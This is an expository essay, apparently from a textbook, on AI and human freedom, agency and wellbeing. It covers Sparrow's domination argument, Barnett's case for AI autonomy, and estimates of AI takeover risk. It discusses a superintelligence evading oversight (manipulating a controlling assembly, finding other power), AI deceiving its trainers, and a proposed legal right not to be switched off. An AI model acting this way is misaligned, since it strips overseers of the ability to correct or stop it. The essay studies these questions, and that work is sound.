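A hospital can guard against AI mistakes by keeping doctors who can read scans. But suppose AI systems ran hospitals, courts and power stations almost perfectly, cared about everyone's interests, and left people healthier and richer than ever. Some philosophers think people would still have lost their freedom. Others think people's lives would go less well because they would have little left to do that mattered. These are separate objections, since freedom doesn't determine whether someone is happy.

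### Sparrow's well-kept pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if computers took control, people might be lucky enough to become their pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said he would like that. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster, however kind the owner. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in premises, which come to roughly this:

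1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. A being dominates people if it is able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it never does.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to do this.
5. People would therefore be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, and should not want one to exist.

Sparrow takes this idea of domination from Philip Pettit, who considers interference arbitrary when the people subject to it have no control over it. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

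Governments interfere with people too, by taxing them and locking some of them up. Republican philosophers think citizens can still be free if they can challenge the government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow grants that a friendly superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and then do it. But if it stopped listening, they could not overthrow it, so they would always depend on its goodwill.

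Sparrow also expects this dependence to spoil everyday life. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. People at the mercy of a superintelligence would have reason to flatter it and would find it harder to make plans, like employees whose boss has a temper. But this harm might fade. If the AI had behaved impeccably for two hundred years, few people would worry about it, and Sparrow's complaint would be only about people's status.

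### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies that the same argument would apply to God, who could interfere in anyone's life without anyone being able to stop it. Luck borrows Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne derives perfect goodness. Such a God would be at least as friendly as any AI, but people could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist, so anyone who hopes that God exists must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

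Some people would accept that conclusion. Christopher Hitchens compared God's rule to a totalitarian dictatorship and was glad to think that God did not exist. The two cases also differ, because this God is good by definition, while people would have to infer an AI's goodness from its design and behaviour, and could be wrong. That difference makes the AI less safe, but Sparrow's complaint would remain even if people could be certain of its goodwill.

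Luck suggests giving up the first premise. Luck imagines that AI's inventions make humanity rich and decadent, and that people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. In one future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all the aliens. In another, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, as much freedom as they can have under a being that would interfere only when that was right.

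Luck uses the example of parents, citing Anca Gheaus's argument that they should have some power over their children that the children cannot control, because removing it would also damage care and intimacy. Luck uses this example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

The alien example shows that somebody should sometimes stop people from doing terrible things, but not that whoever stops them should be beyond their control. Police and courts already stop people from harming others, and citizens can appeal against their decisions or vote to reform them. Luck could answer that these checks would fail here, because the citizens themselves want the attack. That seems right, but it supports only a power to prevent atrocities. An AI with just that power would have no say over where people lived or how they ran their schools.

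Luck and Sparrow disagree less than they first appear to. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would make people less free, and isn't confident that a real one would be good enough to justify this. Sparrow accepts that people might in some circumstances have reason to become AI's pets. They still disagree about whether people should object to the loss of freedom if the AI were good enough.

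### Would binding limits make people free?

Sparrow's argument depends on the AI being able to act against people's interests, so engineers might try to remove that ability by limiting the AI's goals or capabilities.

Sparrow doubts that engineers could build an AI that could never want to harm people, and questions whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent at all. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Sparrow's better objection is that fixing an AI's motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people. A system built this way in 1950 might still be trying, out of kindness, to cure people of homosexuality, and no protest could change its aims.

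Limits on what the AI can do look more promising. Suppose a city lets an AI run its water, transport and housing, but each decision takes effect only after thirty days, and a citizens' assembly can cancel it before then. The assembly also controls the AI's only power supply. If these arrangements work, people control the AI's interference, so it would no longer dominate them and would be more like a very able civil servant.

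Sparrow would reply that a superintelligence could get around any such arrangement, perhaps by manipulating the assembly or finding another power supply. He takes this assumption from Bostrom and others and doesn't defend it independently. Limits that worked would answer his argument, so the dispute is about whether any limits could work on a superintelligence. The assumption is much less plausible for weaker systems, some of which might still be able to run a city. It also matters who controls the limits. If three officials controlled the power supply, they might be able to dominate everyone else through the AI.

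Limits might also wrong the AI. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AI systems came to have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially concerned about people creating human-grade AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators. An AI controlled through its power supply could at least have wishes of its own, but because others could switch it off at will, it would be in much the same position as Pettit's horse. If such an AI had moral status, people might be able to secure their own freedom only by dominating it.

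### Does human control matter in itself?

Many people would give up some control in exchange for much better government. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. This is hard to dispute if control matters only for its results and the AI would do better.

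We can test whether control matters in itself by imagining two islands with equally good schools, clinics and ferries. On one, the islanders spent years arguing about them and then built them. On the other, an AI provided everything while the islanders went fishing. Many people would prefer to belong to the first island, but this may be because they value the friendships and pride that came from the work. If the fishermen had as many friends and were as proud of their catches, the preference might be weaker.

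Each person's share of collective control is also tiny. A voter in a country of 50 million has almost no chance of deciding a national election, so she would lose very little personal influence if elections ended, but she would lose her standing as one of the people the government must answer to. Under an AI ruler, unlike under a human dictator, citizens could all remain each other's equals. Someone who values democracy mainly because it stops some people from dominating others would therefore have less reason to object to rule by AI than to rule by a king.

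It is easier to believe that control over one's own life matters in itself. Suppose a mother chose her daughter's husband, job and flat, and chose well. The daughter could still complain that these were her decisions to make. She could make the same complaint about an AI that made those choices, but not about one that only ran the ferries, because how to run them was never her decision.

People who care only about results still have a reason to keep control for now, because they need to check whether the AI is doing well and correct it if it isn't. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* allows that a future beyond human control could be good for people, but describes this as very hard to achieve, especially if people lost control unintentionally. A long record of good decisions by AI would weaken this practical reason for keeping control, but it would not satisfy people who value control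 for its own sake.

### Could humanity decline like the aristocracy?

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2025) argues that humanity's loss of power need not be bad if it is peaceful. In that case, humans would have a shrinking share of wealth, prestige and decisions, but AI systems would not kill them, impoverish them or take away all their rights. Barnett compares this to the industrial revolution, when the landowning aristocracy lost its dominance but many aristocrats prospered.

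Barnett takes the comparison from Beren Millidge, who intended it as a warning. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge says the aristocrats lost power partly because most of the new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud similarly says that kings once had absolute power but ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act.

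An invented example shows how both Barnett and Millidge could be right. Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year on it, AI systems own the other 1% and earn 10%, and both reinvest all their earnings. After a century, humans are about 130 times richer but own slightly less than half of all wealth. After two centuries, they are richer still but own less than 1%.

Barnett also argues that AI systems might deserve their share. Parents let their children grow up, make their own choices and perhaps become powerful. If an AI had the kind of mind that entitles a person to freedom, Barnett sees no good reason to treat it differently just because it is not biological. But Barnett accepts that people should extend such freedoms cautiously, since they know much less about how AI systems will behave than about how children do.

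Some readers of the two posts disputed the history. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that people notice the families that survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A third reader doubted that AI systems could gain wealth by earning wages, as industrial workers did, because AI systems are easy to copy and competition could push their wages down to the cost of running them. Barnett replied that wages might stay higher for a while, for example if regulation made new AI systems expensive to create.

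A more serious objection is that AI systems might not be conscious. The aristocracy's decline was good largely because millions of other people gained from it. If AI systems have no experiences, their gains might not matter, and then nobody would benefit from humanity's loss. Barnett suspects that advanced AI will have morally relevant experiences, and leans towards thinking that meaningful preferences are enough for its gains to matter. But another reader pointed out that training shapes those preferences. The reader expected that if Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet legal rights and then asked for them back, the model would simply agree.

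One commenter called Barnett's view "advance capitulation to whoever takes over". People who learned to value whoever replaced them would be content, but the same method would reconcile them to almost anything. Barnett could answer that people should care about AI systems because of what their minds are like, not because they are taking over. It is harder to answer the commenter's other question, which is whether AI systems would include humans in their moral circle even if humans included them in theirs.

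In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett argues that the law could protect people from AI, as it already protects each person from billions of others who could easily overpower them. Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees could have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests. The law protects weak people partly because the strong need it too, and may be weak themselves one day. AI systems might need laws to deal with each other, but those laws would not have to protect humans.

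The comparison also fails to separate power over others from power over one's own life, a distinction that matters for agency. A duke who lost his tenants and his seat in parliament lost power over other people, to which he arguably had no right. He could still run his own life, and he eventually had one vote like everyone else. Humanity could similarly give up any claim to rule over AI systems without losing much that was rightfully its own. But people would lose something rightfully theirs if they also lost the power to govern themselves, and a small share of wealth and influence might not be enough to protect that power.

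### Agents, patients and achievements

People whose rights were safe might still have little reason to do anything. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, distinguishes moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, whose welfare matters but who do not set and pursue moral goals. A baby is only a patient, while most adults are both. Danaher argues that robots and AI will lead people to act more as patients and less as agents.

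Danaher's example is the film *Wall-E*, in which robots that seem to care about their human passengers carry them around a spaceship on motorised chairs and keep them supplied with junk food and entertainment. The passengers would be in trouble even if they had lost no skills, because they have no reason to use them. Danaher thinks this would threaten the foundations of liberal democracy, which assumes that people can and will act as responsible agents. It would also make living well harder according to the ancient Greek tradition of virtue ethics, in which a good life consists of developing traits such as courage and honesty, something an AI could not do on a person's behalf.

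In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that Danaher needs to support two assumptions: that AI will be friendly, and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The first is true by definition if the AI is well-meaning, but the second is open to doubt. Many retired people with good pensions coach children's football or run food banks, so comfort alone does not make people passive. But these retirees often volunteer because nobody else will, and they might stop if an AI did the job better.

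Danaher and Sven Nyholm have made a related argument about work. They hold that how much someone has achieved depends on how valuable the result is, how much it was due to that person rather than luck, how much effort and sacrifice it took, and whether the person chose to do it. Suppose a chemist spends ten years developing a drug. If an AI had designed it and she had only mixed the ingredients, the drug would be just as valuable, but she would have achieved much less. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap. It is the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which an AI causes harm and it is unclear whom to blame.

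Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one he would not be at the top. Yet marathon runners don't retire because cars are faster. The point of a marathon is for a person to run it, so a faster machine takes nothing away from the winner. Drug development is different because its purpose is to cure people. If an AI could have found the same drug in an afternoon, the chemist's ten years of work begin to seem unnecessary.

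Critics question how much follows from this. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce people's opportunities for achievement overall. The chemist's case supports only the weak claim, because the chemist might use her free time to achieve something else. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens meaningful work, but argues that the idea of an achievement gap is ambiguous.

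The strong claim is most plausible if AI can do everything. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology does any useful task better than people can. Losing their jobs would make people redundant only in a shallow sense, since they could still spend their time on their families and hobbies. They would be deeply redundant if those activities became unnecessary too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brain. A robot might be better than parents at raising their children.

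Bostrom thinks such a world could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and beautiful experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole herself with a club, so a robot can't do it for her. Other purposes might survive because they require a particular person. If a man promised his dying wife that he would tend her grave himself, no machine could keep the promise for him.

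Nothing terrible happens when a golfer misses, so these purposes may seem trivial beside curing a disease. But a world in which nothing terrible could happen would have obvious advantages, and few people would want to bring back smallpox to give doctors a purpose. People could also lose purpose without losing control. The citizens' assembly that controls the AI's power supply would be free by Sparrow's standard, but its members might still have nothing useful to do except watch the AI.

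### One comfortable life and three theories

Whether such a life would be worse for the person living it depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three groups. Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more its pleasure outweighs its suffering. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it goes better the more the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

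Suppose Elena lives in a harbour town that AI runs. She is healthy, swims every morning and has close friends. She used to sit on the harbour council, which spent years arguing about a new breakwater. The AI built one in a month, and it was better than anything the council had planned. The council no longer meets, and nothing Elena does affects how the town develops.

The table compares her life with an equally comfortable one in which she still has real influence. It covers three variations on her story and assumes an objective list that includes achievement and self-direction.

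| Version of the story | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena misses the council | Somewhat worse, because missing it is unpleasant | Worse, because she wants a say and has none | Worse |
| She stops missing it | No worse | No worse, unless her earlier wishes still count | Worse |
| The AI sets up a sham council, and she believes it is real | No worse | Worse, because she wants a real say | Worse, and she is also deceived |
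| Her daughter grows up never wanting a say | No worse | No worse | Worse |

The sham council separates hedonists from the others most clearly. Elena enjoys the meetings as much as ever, so a hedonist can't say that her own life is going worse because her votes do nothing. Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) raises the same problem. The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can reply that people may refuse out of habit or fear, so their refusal doesn't show that the machine would be bad for them.

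Desire-satisfaction theorists have more trouble with the second version, in which Elena's wishes have adapted to what she can get. Some of them count only the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. On this view, if she would want a say after a few months on a working council, her life is worse than it seems to her. It is harder to draw that conclusion about her daughter, who might try a council and find it boring.

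Objective-list theorists can say that the daughter is missing something, but they have to explain why it would be good for her if she neither wants nor enjoys it. They also have to decide how much it matters. Elena has friendship, health and time to read, and some very influential people have none of these. If freedom from domination is added to the list, Sparrow's complaint becomes a complaint about wellbeing too. Otherwise, someone could agree with Sparrow that Elena is unfree and still think her life is going very well.

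The verdicts also depend on which life we compare Elena's with. A woman who sews shirts for twelve hours a day in a country with rigged elections has little influence to lose. If AI gave her Elena's life, nearly all hedonists, desire-satisfaction theorists and objective-list theorists would agree she was better off.

A well-meaning AI might not force people to choose between comfort and influence. If achievement and self-direction are good for people, an AI that cared about Elena could have left the breakwater to the council, even if the council took ten years to build it and it leaked. Sparrow would point out that the council would then meet only with the AI's permission.

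## How likely are these threats, and which come first?

Human extinction would be much worse than Elena's comfortable loss of influence, but how much attention each threat deserves also depends on how likely it is and what people can do about it. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI takeover from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Philosophers who give a probability are reporting a credence, which is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true. Someone with a 20% credence in takeover thinks it is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five.

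Philosophers often try to make such numbers less arbitrary by splitting an outcome into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying them. Policy researchers more often survey many experts and combine their answers.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People who doubt the conclusion usually attack stories about how AI might kill everyone. Cappelen and his co-authors ask the doubters to explain instead how humanity survives the next few thousand years, and they consider four such survival stories.

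In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to pose these threats. A shortage of training data might slow progress for a decade or two, but that would do little to reduce the risk over thousands of years. AI systems could also be dangerous in large numbers even if none were superintelligent.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Governments and companies would have to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up the profits and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody but made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. But cars, which kill over a million people a year, remain legal. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and a small change to the system would not have prevented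 it. The attack on Hugging Face meets the first condition better than the second, because people can blame OpenAI for setting impossible tasks and failing to keep the agents apart.

The third story is alignment, in which AI becomes extremely powerful but has no reason to destroy humanity. The AI could be merely indifferent to people, but that situation might not last. If a company built an AI that left to explore space and ignored humanity, the company would then build another that stayed and made money.

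Finally, people might oversee AI well enough to always detect and disable a dangerous system. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks add up. For example, if the chance of a fatal failure were only 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. AI could help improve safety, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times as AI gains new abilities.

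### From four guesses to one number

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight save humanity, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then

(1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The table gives the results for five imaginary forecasters in Cappelen and colleagues' paper.

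| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's figure comes from 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22%. With the other factors unchanged, the figure would fall to 4% if she were 90% confident in alignment and rise to 39% if she were only 10% confident. Her answer depends heavily on one guess, for which she has little direct evidence.

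Cappelen and colleagues accept that reasonable disagreements about the inputs produce very different answers, but they still think the calculation makes optimism harder to defend. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50% can keep the chance of destruction below 5% only by being at least 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work. That is a fair challenge, but the formula also assumes that humanity is certain to be destroyed if all four stories fail. A misaligned AI that nobody could control might still prefer trade to war, as Thompson's model suggests. Cappelen and colleagues allow other survival stories to be added, and one with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column.

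The calculation also leaves out much of what threatens human agency. "Destruction" covers extinction, a drastic, lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes cases where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, so Elena's town counts as a success. An accumulative collapse caused by many weaker systems is also hard to include, as Vredenburgh complained. Even after a technical plateau, people could lose their judgement to the AI they already had.

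### Carlsmith's estimate and the trouble with multiplying

The best-known earlier calculation is Joseph Carlsmith's, which predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically, 80% that people would have strong incentives to build it, and 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. He then gave a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones would seek power in very damaging ways, 40% that this would end in humanity's permanent disempowerment, and 95% that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The result was about 5%, which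 he later raised to over 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this method tends to produce numbers that are too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Getting through the early stages would have been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances at the later stages should have been higher. People also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and they forget other routes to the same result.

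Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each story is if the earlier ones have failed. This is the right question, but it is hard to answer. If alignment fails because AI systems have learned to deceive the people training them, those systems would probably be good at deceiving their overseers too. If the alignment fan therefore lowered her estimate of the chance that oversight works from 40% to 10%, her estimate of the chance of destruction would rise from 22% to 32%.

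Multiplying probabilities is still useful for finding out where people disagree. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 50% may find that they disagree only about whether governments could enforce a ban.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) took the other approach. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the MIT repository's 24 types of risk, and experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

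The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and power centralisation 18%, if organisations and governments carried on as they were. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" was not among these five. It was also not among the five risks that experts most often chose as a top concern, or the five that kept more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Even with those precautions, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe.

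Experts do worry about human agency. Power centralisation, which is also a threat to agency, came second among their top concerns, chosen by 23.5%. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, civil rights and democratic norms, but had none for agency itself. An expert who expected people to stay healthy and rich while machines made their decisions would have struggled to record this as severe. This may partly explain why overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. One expert who chose loss of agency as a top concern said that people would neglect it over the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes.

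These percentages can't be compared with the chances of destruction in the earlier table, because any loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more damage than that. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The percentages for different risks also can't be combined without knowing how the risks are related. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if the catastrophes always happened together.

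The experts disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophic harm was, especially from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no track record to go by. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons, although their estimates of expected severity clustered around "substantial" harm. The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, since some members volunteered. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

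The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved, describing wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. It judges that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed to cause it but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. On autonomy, it reports early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people trust its answers too readily. The evidence is therefore better for the threat to autonomy than for loss of control, though loss of control would probably do more damage. This is a large part of why people disagree about priorities.

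### The case for putting extinction first

In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would prevent all the generations that might have followed.

The case for reducing the risk of extinction can be made without counting future generations. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Few other policies could do as much. But nobody knows whether a given safety programme would reduce the risk by that much or by a thousandth as much, which would save 8,000 lives on average.

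Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that preventing extinction this century gains little if the danger persists afterwards. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. On average, it can expect to survive four more centuries. If people removed the whole risk for this century only, it could expect to survive five. The gain would be one century at any constant level of risk. Anyone who thinks preventing extinction now would secure millions of years therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to pass. It might pass if AI were reliably aligned, but not if people depended on oversight that eventually failed.

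Irreversibility is another reason to put extinction first. A country that spends too much on preventing a takeover can cut the budget next year, but nobody can correct a mistake after everyone is dead. This argument applies equally to a dictatorship that could never fall or a permanent loss of human influence, so it supports putting all irreversible losses first, whether or not anyone dies.

### The case for present harms

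People who want to address present harms first can point to actual victims, such as the Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters. Officials knew how to stop harming those parents, whereas no one can say with similar confidence which research would prevent an AI takeover.

A harm that is certain to happen should count in full, but an uncertain harm should still count, just as homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen.

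The argument from justice is harder to answer. A government that is falsely accusing parents of fraud has a duty to stop, and hoping to save millions of lives through safety research doesn't excuse it from that duty. The people AI harms are also often not the ones who decide how to build it. In the Delphi study, experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing those risks.

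Justice is not always a reason to put present harms first, though. A child born this year could be a victim of an AI takeover in 2050, and she has had no say in how companies build AI either. The duty to stop a wrong also rules out some government actions, but it doesn't determine how a government should spend the rest of its budget.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics think that talking about extinction harms the victims of today's AI. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Attention is limited, so a minister who spends time on superintelligence has less time for existing problems such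 as the tax authority's algorithm.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

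This is good evidence that members of the public can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about the minister, because a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, while a government department that hires five people to study AI takeover may have to do without five people who would have audited benefit systems. To test the claim about governments, researchers would have to track budgets, laws and staff time before and after catastrophe became a popular subject.

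### Can the accumulative view reconcile the two sides?

Kasirzadeh argues that her accumulative hypothesis can reconcile people who focus on AI's current harms with those who focus on existential risk. If disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs could eventually cause society to collapse, then reducing those harms also reduces existential risk, and the two groups disagree less than they thought.

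The proposal works best for harms that clearly weaken society as a whole, such as attacks on hospitals. It works less well for harms such as an AI system unfairly rejecting job applications from a small religious minority. This may do almost nothing to make civilisation more fragile, so someone who cared only about accumulative risk would give it low priority. Someone who cares about justice would reasonably object that the applicants matter for their own sake.

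The proposal also gives governments no guidance on how to divide their money if a decisive takeover is possible too. Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks may make society more resilient without making an advanced AI system less likely to deceive its developers. Kasirzadeh herself recommends different precautions for the two kinds of risk, so the two sides would still compete for funds even if they agreed about what matters.

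### When one remedy makes another threat worse

Some precautions do more than compete for money. The table lists several that could reduce one threat while increasing another.

| Remedy | Threat it could reduce | Threat it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Merging AI companies into one project | Takeover by an AI that rivals rushed to build | Power concentration |
| Making AI more obedient | AI takeover | A coup by whoever gives the orders |
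| Releasing open models | Power concentration | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Giving AI systems legal rights | Conflict between AI and people | Gradual disempowerment, if AI systems come to own most wealth |
| Preventing AI accidents | Deaths and damage now | Takeover later, if only an accident would have led to a ban |

People who agree on how likely each threat is can still disagree about central control, because they may disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a single project would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 3% but raise the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 1% to 4%. The chance that one or the other happens would rise from 6% to 7%, so the project would look like a mistake to anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be only half as bad would count each percentage point of its risk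 as half a point. By that count, the expected harm would fall from 5.5 to 5, and the project would look worthwhile.

The conflict over accidents comes from Cappelen and colleagues, who imagine that safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts AI research, and some years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should also work on "accident leveraging", which means making an accident or near miss more likely to lead to a ban. They suggest that this gives some reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over laws that require a licence in advance, since licences would prevent more accidents.

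That last suggestion is hard to accept because it would expose some people to harm in the hope of changing others' minds. Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that anyone should let a particular accident happen, and they point out that a near miss might be enough to produce a ban. Governments could therefore keep the licences and require companies to publish their near misses, much as airlines already report theirs to regulators.

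Their advice on alignment and oversight can also conflict. If AI systems are neither friendly nor hostile, treating them as partners and giving them rights may help keep the peace. But oversight requires people to monitor the same systems and switch off any that misbehave. A legal right not to be switched off would make a system harder to oversee, but without that right it might have less reason to cooperate.

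Other measures help against several threats at once. If a ministry keeps enough trained caseworkers to run its benefits system by hand, it can take decisions back from AI and switch off a system that behaves suspiciously, and its staff might refuse an unlawful order. These measures would do little to stop a superintelligence, so anyone who thinks a takeover is likely will still want tighter controls on the companies building AI.
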